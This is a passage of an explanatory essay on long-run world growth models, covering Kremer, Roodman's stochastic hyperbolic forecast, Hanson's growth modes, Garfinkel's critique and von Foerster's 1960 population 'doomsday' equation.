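| Tasmania | 68 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

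Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Five regions is a small sample, and those odds assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. Geography makes that doubtful. A larger landmass probably has more plants and animals that people can domesticate, so farming could start earlier there even if the number of potential inventors made no difference. The ranking by population density is also less clear than the ranking by technology, since Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia. Kremer attributes this to the desert that covers much of the mainland, but that is also a difference in geography.

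The model predicts the regions' ranking by population density better than it predicts the densities themselves. Its density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. It also matches the Old World's density only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in the regressions. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including that the starting population was underestimated and that the regions differed in land quality.

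The match for the Old World is also very sensitive to small changes in the model, because in 1500 the model places the region very close to its singular date. Making the effect of population on growth just 1% weaker would cut the predicted density from 4.85 to about 1.9 people per square kilometre. So the comparison supports the idea that larger connected populations advance faster, but provides little evidence of how much faster.

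### Did better technology lead to more people?

Kremer's tests assume the Malthusian half of the loop. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. If Malthus was right, countries with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes.

The time since a country's people took up farming served as a measure of technology that didn't itself depend on population. Countries that started earlier had better communications, industry and transport by the year 1000. Across 147 countries, population density in 1500 was about 1.1% higher where people had farmed for 1% longer, and about 0.6% higher where land was 1% more productive. Neither farming history nor land productivity had a statistically detectable effect on income per person, and the estimated effects were only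 about a tenth as large as those on density.

An early start in farming might reflect something else that made a society successful. To check, Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in timing that they could trace to the number of domesticable plants and animals native to each region in prehistory. The estimated effect on density rose to about 2.1%, in a smaller sample of 96 countries. This is good evidence that technology raised population. It also strengthens the geographical objection to Kremer's five regions, because it shows that native species affected how many people lived in a place thousands of years later.

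The data are a weakness. Ashraf and Galor take population figures for individual countries from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which is the use of the atlas that Guinnane criticizes most. Their incomes come from Maddison, who covers far fewer countries in this period. If Maddison filled gaps by assuming that incomes stayed near subsistence, the data would show no effect on income whether or not Malthus was right. Ashraf and Galor cite Maddison's denial that he did this and report that their results hold under several checks for the problem. They also cite separate studies of England and Sweden, which found that higher incomes led to more births and fewer deaths.

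## What does the record predict once chance is built into the model?

If the pattern since 10,000 BCE continues exactly as Roodman's model describes it, world output has an even chance of becoming infinite by about 2047. The model combines hyperbolic growth with random shocks. Roodman doesn't take that date literally, but thinks it would be a mistake to ignore a forecast from a model that fits most of the record. He finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019.

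In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues made an earlier forecast of this kind. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of day suggests to Roodman that they were not entirely serious. When that date came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Population growth had begun to slow after 1968, and by 2020 it was half its peak rate.

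### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that forecasts improve when people combine an inside view with an outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the tasks left on a half-built railway, while the outside view starts from what happened in similar cases, such as how late other railways opened.

An inside view of the world economy, as Roodman describes it, suggests slow, steady growth. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing to 0.7% a year by 2100. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and poorer countries can grow faster only until they catch up. World growth should therefore settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's outside view is based only on how the growth rate has changed as output has risen over twelve thousand years.

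Roodman argues only that the conflict between the inside and outside views is informative, not that the outside view should be preferred. This outside view is also unusual. Outside views normally draw on many similar cases, such as other railways, but there is only one world economy. The model gets its "similar cases" by treating each of 35 output figures as a random outcome that depends on the previous figure, which works only if the same equation held from the Stone Age to 2019.

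### Why luck has to compound

Kremer's regression (*Why would growth speed up as the world gets bigger?*) treats luck as an error added to each period's growth. Roodman shows that this is inconsistent when periods differ in length. Suppose the following equation holds for every five-year period, with δ for any constant growth or decay:

growth over five years = sy^B + δ + error

Applying the five-year equation twice gives growth over ten years. An error in the first five years changes y, which changes the term sy^B in the next five, so the correct equation for ten years is more complicated than the one for five. Kremer's method uses the simple form for both, and for periods of thousands of years.

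If B is 1, for example, a plague that kills a third of the population also cuts its growth rate by a third until numbers recover. Good luck compounds in the same way, so a few possible histories end up far ahead of the rest. Adding a single error term at the end of each period does not capture this lopsided spread.

Roodman measured the difference by simulating histories with a known B of 0.55 and estimating B with each method. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.14 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. Kremer's estimates were too high by only 0.02 on average, so the method's main weakness is imprecision. Roodman acknowledges that the test favours his method, because the simulated histories came from his equation.

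### A random shock at every instant

The equation borrows from finance, where economists model prices that move randomly all the time:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in world output Y over an instant dt. The term sY^(1+B) is reinvestment, the part of output that goes into the people, machines and ideas that raise later output. When δ is negative, the term δY is depreciation, such as machines wearing out and people losing skills. In the last term, which represents chance, dW is a random nudge up or down, independent of earlier ones, and σ sets how strong the nudges are. Because the nudges arrive at every instant, the equation gives consistent results for a decade and for a millennium.

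The expression under the square root ties the size of the shocks to the other two terms. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable. But B then has to describe both how growth accelerates and how shocks grow with the economy, so the model's estimate of the role of chance in history may be wrong.

The solution relies on a change of variable. Without depreciation or chance, hyperbolic growth follows y^(−B) = sB(T − t), as in the first section. The left-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date T. So let X = Y^(−B). With depreciation and chance restored, the equation becomes

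dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The second part of c appears because X is a curved function of Y, so equal rises and falls in Y don't cancel out in X.

When B is positive, X shrinks as output grows, though it also fluctuates randomly. Output becomes infinite (an "explosion") exactly when X reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and financial economists later used it to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability of every possible value of X at any later date. Roodman can use it to calculate how likely each output figure was, given the one before, and find the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole record most likely.

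The 2047 date follows from those values. With output in billions of 1990 dollars, X was about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE, 0.026 in 1820 and 0.00206 in 2019. At its 2019 level, X falls by about 0.000072 a year on average, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 28 years.

### The estimates

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the median explosion year is 8 years, which gives a 95% range of about 2031 to 2063. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, and chance adds further spread. Even if the estimates were exactly right, the explosion would come between 2039 and 2059 in about 90% of the model's possible futures, and earlier or later in the rest.

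The preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are very speculative and because Roodman thinks language, which developed 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. It also uses roughly one figure per decade after 1950 instead of one per year. Output tends to bounce back after a recession, and fitting the model to those short-term swings would make the link between size and growth look weaker than it is.

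| Data | B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| World output from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
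| World income per person from 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| French income per person from 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

France stands in for the world's most productive economies because it ranked near the top in both Roman and modern times and has good records.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the forecast. When Roodman scaled the early figures down, cutting the oldest by 63%, the median moved to 2050. When he scaled them up, multiplying the oldest by 2.7, it moved to 2043. The forecast is stable because X had already covered more than 96% of the distance to zero by 1820, and the remaining time depends mostly on modern output.

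The fit also tests exponential growth, since the equation reduces to exponential growth with shocks when s is zero. The data reject that version very strongly. This is good evidence against a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but it doesn't test hyperbolic growth against a series of exponential phases with different rates (*Is it one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?*).

The estimate of B also bears on whether ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's model with several inputs, a B of 0.55 implies that the same spending on innovation produced about as much technology late in the record as early on. The modern American data of Bloom and colleagues imply a steep decline in the technology produced by the same spending. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years without a clear trend over the longer record.

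### Where the model fails

In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This test is easy to pass because the range of possible histories is so wide. Roodman shows a set of 20 simulations in which one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

Predicting each figure from the one before is a harder test. If the model is right, the actual figures should be spread across the predicted range, with no pattern from one to the next. Roodman instead finds that the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall higher and higher in the range, and that from 1960 on each falls lower than the last. A formal test rejects the hypothesis that the errors are independent (p = 0.007). Another test finds no problem with the figures' spread across the range, but Roodman suspects that 35 observations are too few to reveal one.

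The pattern remains when Roodman predicts each figure using only earlier data. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. Growth therefore seems to have broken from its earlier pattern twice, running faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower than predicted since 1960.

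The fitted equation's growth rate is also well above recent growth in absolute terms. For an economy of 2019's size, its systematic growth, sY^B, is about 7% a year, while output in Roodman's data grew by 2.9% between 2018 and 2019. This difference is why the model puts the explosion 28 years after 2019, while the illustration in the first section, which started from the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019, took 41 years with almost the same B.

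In Roodman's model, the next step depends only on the current level of output, so sixty years of slow growth affect the forecast only by slightly changing the estimates of s, B, δ and σ. In a model with memory, those years might also count as evidence that something had changed.

The results for other series are worse. For income per person, the median path from 10,000 BCE explodes by about 6800 BCE, and for France by about 6700 BCE. Actual incomes hardly rose for another eight thousand years. Matching the sudden take-off of recent centuries requires a high B, which also produces a take-off in the Stone Age. Roodman expected a poor fit, because societies reinvest total output, not output per person.

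For population, the model cannot represent a lasting change in how many children people want. It therefore counts the fall in fertility as a run of bad luck, after which hyperbolic growth should resume, and predicts an explosion in 2175.

I think these two results weaken the forecast for world output more than the headline fit suggests. Before 1800, most of the rise in output came from population growth, which the model describes fairly well but which has since slowed. Between 1950 and 2019, income per person, which the model describes least well, accounted for about 58% of the rise in output on a logarithmic scale.

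The data don't settle whether the take-off was a fluke or nearly inevitable. When they are extended back to 1 million BCE, with yearly figures for the modern period, an economy that starts at that date's output has a 97.8% chance of never exploding. Only one of 99 simulated histories takes off, and the rest decay. Using one figure per decade after 1950 lowers the chance of never exploding to 61%, and starting in 10,000 BCE lowers it to almost nothing.

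Roodman offers two explanations for the 97.8%. Humanity may have been lucky, since only a species that took off could study the question, or the model may leave out too much. For instance, it has no Malthusian mechanism to keep a small population from dying out, and it uses the same numbers before and after the development of language. The second explanation seems much more likely to me, given how badly the model describes income.

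### What a probability of 10^(−69) means

Starting from 2019, the preferred version of the model gives a probability of about 10^(−69) that output never explodes.

The number is so small because the equation puts no ceiling on output and doesn't let growth settle at a constant rate. Output either explodes or decays towards zero, and it tends to decay only when depreciation outweighs reinvestment. With the preferred estimates, that happens when world output is below about $69 million a year, so random shocks would first have to shrink the 2019 economy about a million-fold.

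The 10^(−69) is the probability of such a collapse if the equation is true. It doesn't include the chance that the equation is false, or that it was once true and no longer is. Someone who is 90% sure of the model, and thinks there's an even chance of an explosion if the model is wrong, should give a 5% probability to no explosion. It would make no practical difference if the 10^(−69) were 10^(−20). Nobody should be anywhere near 90% sure of this model, since it fails its own tests and implies that infinite output, which is physically impossible, is almost certain.

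The model can still have a more modest use. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post about when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, advises against using the model to predict dates, because other forecasts use more relevant information. The post recommends it as a reply to people who say that a great acceleration would be unprecedented or out of line with history. That seems right, because growth has sped up many times in the historical record, even if we can't tell from the record when it will do so next.

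### How Roodman interprets infinity

Like others who work with these models, Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation is missing something, and he considers three possibilities.

One possible reason the equation predicts infinity is that it ignores delays. It assumes that innovation happens in infinitely many tiny steps and spreads around the world instantly. This may be close enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but perhaps not when it grows by 1% an hour. In an example from Roodman's blog post, an economy reinvests once per generation, and its output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. The next figure would be 1,764. An economy that grows in steps like these never reaches infinity, but its growth keeps accelerating and it still becomes enormous.

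The model also fixes the share of output that goes into each input, but people would surely change those shares if the economy began to double every few years.

The third omission is nature. The economy runs on energy from the sun and the Earth's interior, and on resources that it can use up (*Can each technology level off while the whole keeps accelerating?* covers the physical ceilings). To see what depletion could do, Roodman reran the simulation in which an economy with technology, machines, people and skills explodes around 1800. Natural resources stayed fixed in the original run, but in the new one they start out plentiful, renew themselves by 0.1% a year and shrink in proportion to output.

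At first the change helps. While output is small, resources slowly build up, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. But then the growing economy uses resources much faster than they renew. The stock plummets, and output falls to zero with it.

Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would react before the end. The rates of renewal and depletion are illustrative, so the simulation provides no evidence about how likely a collapse is. It is meant to answer people who reject all models of accelerating growth because they lead to infinity. This model has the same feedback loop and long acceleration, but output never becomes infinite.

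In these models, growth almost never stays constant when every input, including technology and population, depends on output. Standard growth models produce steady growth by assuming that technology and population grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman takes the forecast as a sign that the world economy may be more prone to extremes than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could boom again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

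### Davidson's reasons to discount the forecast

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson studies whether world growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. He contrasts world output, which has accelerated for 10,000 years, with income per person in the most advanced economies, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up.

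Davidson gives the recent trend more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the long acceleration more weight as the forecast extends further ahead. On this view, Roodman's model is least reliable for the next few decades, when it predicts the explosion.

Davidson's other reason is the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to around 1880. Growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as it did. Roodman's equation leaves the transition out, so it extrapolates a feedback loop even though one part of the loop no longer operates (*Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?*).

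Davidson and Roodman disagree about how well economists understand the steady growth since then. Davidson's explanation is that the number of researchers kept rising, which offset the increasing amount of research each discovery took. Roodman is less convinced by explanations that depend on steady population growth, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. If Davidson is right, growth should stay steady until that balance changes, but if Roodman's doubts are justified, the steadiness could be a temporary departure from the long-run trend.

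Economists in a survey that Davidson cites gave forecasts close to the recent trend. On average, they expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them gave at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and included no questions about extreme outcomes.

Davidson thinks explosive growth is still possible after the discounts. Growth in Roodman's data first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Roodman's curve and many other simple curves through those points reach 30% within a few decades. Davidson argues that after several tenfold increases in the growth rate, 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another.

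### Growth since 2019

On the model's median path, world output in 2026 would be about 70% above its 2019 level. Steady growth of 3.1% a year, the rate the International Monetary Fund forecast for 2026, would put it about 24% above the 2019 level.

About one in six of the model's simulated futures grow by 3.1% a year or less over the seven years, so the actual result is only mildly surprising under the model. But that share is so high only because the model's random shocks are large. At 2019's level of output, they typically move growth by about 10 percentage points in a single year. In Roodman's data, annual growth in world output ranged from -0.7% to 7.3% between 1950 and 2019. If the shocks were closer to that size, seven years of growth at 3.1% would be much stronger evidence against an expected rate of 7% or more.

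Restarting the same equation from the lower 2026 figure moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2051. Re-estimating the equation with the new data would probably delay it further, as adding data did before. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median was 2031, or 2022 with De Long's output series. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, which is 28 years after the data ends, compared with 31 years for the 2031 estimate.

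## Is it one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?

Roodman's results don't rule out a series of constant growth rates. In this alternative, the growth rate jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialized, with no upward trend in between.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted this idea to world output. He used De Long's series but replaced its Stone Age figures with two newer estimates, based partly on genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

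Hanson's first model adds up four exponentials with different growth rates, each of which he calls a growth mode. A fast-growing mode can start so small that it makes no visible difference for a long time. Once it overtakes the others, the whole economy grows at its rate.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four (years) | Became the largest term | Doubling time, preferred model (years) | Became the largest term |
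|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious meaning. The sum seems to need it only because the change from farming to industry was slower than two exponentials added together would allow. Hanson's preferred model drops it and combines the old mode x and the new mode y by a more flexible formula:

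C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the total is the plain sum of the modes. When a is very large, the total is close to whichever mode is larger, so growth switches abruptly. As a approaches zero, the change becomes very gradual. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson finds this sensible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

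Both of Hanson's models fit closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors his models, because each has eight adjustable numbers, compared with at most three for a hyperbola, and this hyperbola doesn't account for chance.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble the earlier ones. In the preferred model, farming doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson expects such a mode within about 70 years.

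Two jumps are very thin evidence for a forecast like this, and the results depend heavily on the details. The sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The hunting rate depends on very few estimates. If the growth from 10,000 people to 4 million had begun 200,000 years ago instead of two million, the hunter population would have doubled about every 22,000 years, and a jump like the one to farming would now lead to a doubling time of three months instead of 1.3 weeks.

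The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 under the preferred model. Hanson also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The sum-of-four model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth and a crossover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

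Growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than either model implies. A 15-year doubling time means 4.7% a year, and the preferred model's formula gives nearly 6% at its 2020 crossover, rising later to about 12%. The slowdown is therefore a problem for growth modes as well as for Roodman's model.

Hanson suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can start. But he acknowledges in the 2004 essay that nobody knows exactly what made growth rates change. Writing, printing and electricity all appeared during existing modes without starting new ones.

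### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that the economic growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel finds very little support for it. He thinks the evidence is poor and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains it at least as well.

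He traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He then assumes the figures are right and estimates the scale effect B for population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. The estimate isn't clearly above zero until the data extend to about 1750. With data up to 1700, it ranges from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

Giving long intervals more weight, as Kremer did, makes B clearly positive for most of the period. That result comes mainly from one data point, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

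Kremer's figures in the second section show the same thing. Population was about 21 times larger in 1000–1500 than in 5000–1000 BCE, taking a midpoint for each period. With a B of 0.55, it should have grown about five times as fast in the later period, but it grew only 1.6 times as fast.

A single jump in the growth rate also produces a positive B, so using the whole record doesn't settle whether growth followed one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps. Suppose population didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year. The regression would give a positive B because growth was faster when the population was larger, even though size had no effect on growth.

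Archaeology offers a partly independent check. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, to estimate how a region's population changed. Most of the graphs Garfinkel looked at show a concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. Growth in the millennia containing these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This looks more like a growth rate that fluctuated around a constant level than one that rose steadily, but Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that these data are useless for the question.

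Finally, he points out that most economic historians he has read explain the Industrial Revolution by causes particular to that time. In Robert Allen's account, growing trade raised English wages, and England also had cheap coal. That made it worth inventing machines that burned fuel to save labour, and the new industries then supported further invention. If more people meant more ideas, the breakthrough would have been more likely in China, which had something like 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but made little technical progress in the same period.

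Garfinkel also points to the Koreas, where bad institutions held the North's growth to perhaps a tenth of the South's for much of its history. Barriers of some kind might have held back every country before 1800. One possible barrier is limited energy, since farming societies got nearly all of theirs from plants, as food, fodder or firewood.

Newer work on England gives him some support. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that productivity didn't grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. This start from zero looks like a jump, but it took more than two centuries. Kremer's model is also about all the regions in contact with each other, so a flat stretch in one country doesn't refute it.

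### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepts that population estimates for the year 1 are too uncertain to show an acceleration between then and 1500. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same rate would mean about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible. An error of a factor of two or so could therefore account for the whole apparent acceleration.

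Christiano doesn't think losing this evidence favors the view that growth came in separate jumps. He thinks a continuously rising growth rate, with luck playing a large part, is a simpler starting assumption than three separate rates and two changeovers. It also fits the period since 1500, when the data are best and the growth rate rose over several centuries. He argues that the belief in distinct revolutions comes from the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

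Garfinkel answers that he isn't committed to clean exponentials. He thinks the most likely alternative is a "hard-to-characterize mess" in each era, with some rough limit on how fast growth could go. He would also expect a gradual rise after 1500 if a single transition spread unevenly around the world. Maize and potatoes from the Americas gave population an extra, one-time boost at the start of that period.

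Garfinkel lists many ways in which industrial economies differ from farming ones, including energy, transport, education, finance and organised research. Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all those things would have to change together. Garfinkel thinks they did, and offers Allen's chain of causes as an example of how, though he never finds such accounts quite satisfying.

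They also disagree about China. Garfinkel cites historians who think its eighteenth-century population boom came from new crops and wider markets, with little innovation, and that China was not heading for an industrial revolution. Christiano considers a delay of a few centuries ordinary bad luck on a scale of ten thousand years. This is a fair defence of the hyperbolic model, but allowing for that much luck makes the model compatible with almost any explanation of why Britain industrialised first.

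Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel often tests the wrong value of B. Rejecting B = 1 rules out only Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth, because growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero. Garfinkel calls this criticism completely valid. He had begun with B = 1 and only partly rewritten the document. The radiocarbon graphs are also too crude to test smaller values.

Given this objection, Garfinkel's regression on the figures before 1700 does not confirm hyperbolic growth, but it gives little reason to reject it. Its range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, includes exponential growth (B = 0) but also hyperbolic growth, such as B = 0.3. The range narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55, but Garfinkel used ordinary error terms, and Roodman's simulations had shown how imprecise estimates of that kind can be.

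Roodman also objects that people compare the two readings by eye. If the errors can follow any pattern, any curve can fit the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. He knows of no simple equations in which repeated jumps follow from the state of the economy. Still, he concedes that the accelerations may have come in episodes, since output in 1820 was higher than his own model predicted.

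### Two theories of a single take-off

Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997) gives equations for one jump, triggered by education. Technical progress depends on the size of the population and how educated it is. While progress is slow, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worthwhile. The population grows slowly, and progress speeds up slightly with it. Once progress passes a certain speed, parents start to educate their children. Educated children speed up progress further, which makes education more valuable, and the old equilibrium with no schooling disappears. Population growth rises at first, because families can afford more children, and later falls as parents have fewer children and educate them more.

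*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998) explains the start of sustained income growth without relying on education or a link from population to ideas. In its model economy, the same good can be made on farms, which use land, or in factories, which don't. Productivity rises at a fixed rate in both, about 0.1% a year for farms and 1.2% for factories. At first factories are so unproductive that nobody builds one, and population growth absorbs every gain in farming. Wages and the cost of capital stay constant while factory productivity rises, so factories must eventually become profitable. Workers and capital then move into them, and income per person starts to rise because land doesn't limit factory output. In the simulation, the farm sector's share of labour and capital falls below 1% within three generations of 35 years each.

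The second theory makes the awkward assumption that factory methods improved by more than 1% a year for centuries before anyone used them. Its account of land has better support. Bouscasse and colleagues find that land's falling importance explains much of the increase in English output growth during the Industrial Revolution, and more of it than faster productivity growth does.

The long stagnation of living standards before 1800 doesn't favour either Galor and Weil's theory or Hansen and Prescott's over the hyperbolic model. When Galor (2025) writes of "millennia of near stagnation", he is describing living standards, which Kremer's model also holds constant while total output accelerates. The theories differ on how total output grew. In Galor and Weil's model, a growing population slowly speeds up progress until the jump occurs, so it combines gradual acceleration with a separate jump.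 In Hansen and Prescott's model, there is no acceleration until factory production begins.

### What each reading implies for the future

If history followed one curve, growth should accelerate again once something restores the people-ideas-output loop. On such a curve, Christiano's rule of thumb is that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, about 20 years.

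If growth came in separate jumps, history shows that growth rates can rise enormously, but not when the next jump would come or what would cause it. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps would still make at least one more, at some point, more likely than not. The two take-off theories offer less support for this because neither includes a second jump. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth becomes steady once everyone has left farming, and in Galor and Weil's, it becomes steady if population stops growing.

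Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says his best guess is still that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. If Garfinkel is right that it doesn't, he would rely on Hanson's modes instead, which also suggest a dramatic change within about a century, though he grants that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern. He thinks his conclusions would still hold, with somewhat weaker arguments, because the theoretical case that full automation would cause explosive growth doesn't depend on ancient population figures.

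Separate jumps would be a bigger problem for anyone who uses history as evidence that the feedback loop works. If each jump had its own cause, the case for another acceleration has to rest almost entirely on what AI itself can do.

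## Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?

The acceleration most likely stopped because the demographic transition kept extra output from leading to population growth. A forecast from 1960 helps date the change.

### Von Foerster's equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the forecast in *Science*. They argued that a larger population might find it easier to support its members, because people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and work together against nature.

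They therefore used the hyperbolic equation from the first section, and wrote its solution for population N as

N = K/(T − t)^k

Here 1/k is the scale effect B. The three fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. That makes B about 1.01, close to the 1.03 that Kremer later estimated from a much longer record. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

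The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The 5.5-year figure also depends on the equation being right. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, suggests that a singular date around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. But population on that curve grows by only 0.8% a year in 1960, less than half the actual rate. Recent growth rates therefore constrained the date more than the ancient population totals did.

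### How long the forecast held

The three authors defended their calculations against critical letters in *Science*, and the forecast did well for decades. Umpleby, a systems scientist, keeps a list of follow-ups that includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

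The table compares the formula with current United Nations estimates. Each growth rate is the average over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
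| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | infinite in 2026 | about 0.9% so far |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. That is true of the population totals, but the growth rates had diverged from the formula about twenty years earlier. In the 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted and moved ahead of it. From the 1970s it grew more slowly than predicted and gradually lost that lead, so the actual and predicted totals matched around 1993, just as the formula's growth rate was becoming badly wrong.

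After that, the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Comparing population totals exaggerates the equation's failure, though, because a hyperbola turns a small early shortfall into an enormous later one. It is fairer to compare the actual growth rate with the rate the equation predicts for a population of today's size. In the 1960s the world had about 3.4 billion people on average and grew by about 2.1% a year. It now has about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would now be just over 5% a year. Von Foerster's fitted values give about 4.5%. The actual rate is below 1%, so the equation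 is wrong by a factor of about five even when it starts from the correct population.

### What people said when the date passed

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the whole paper, which ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to keep its population steady. That would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people.

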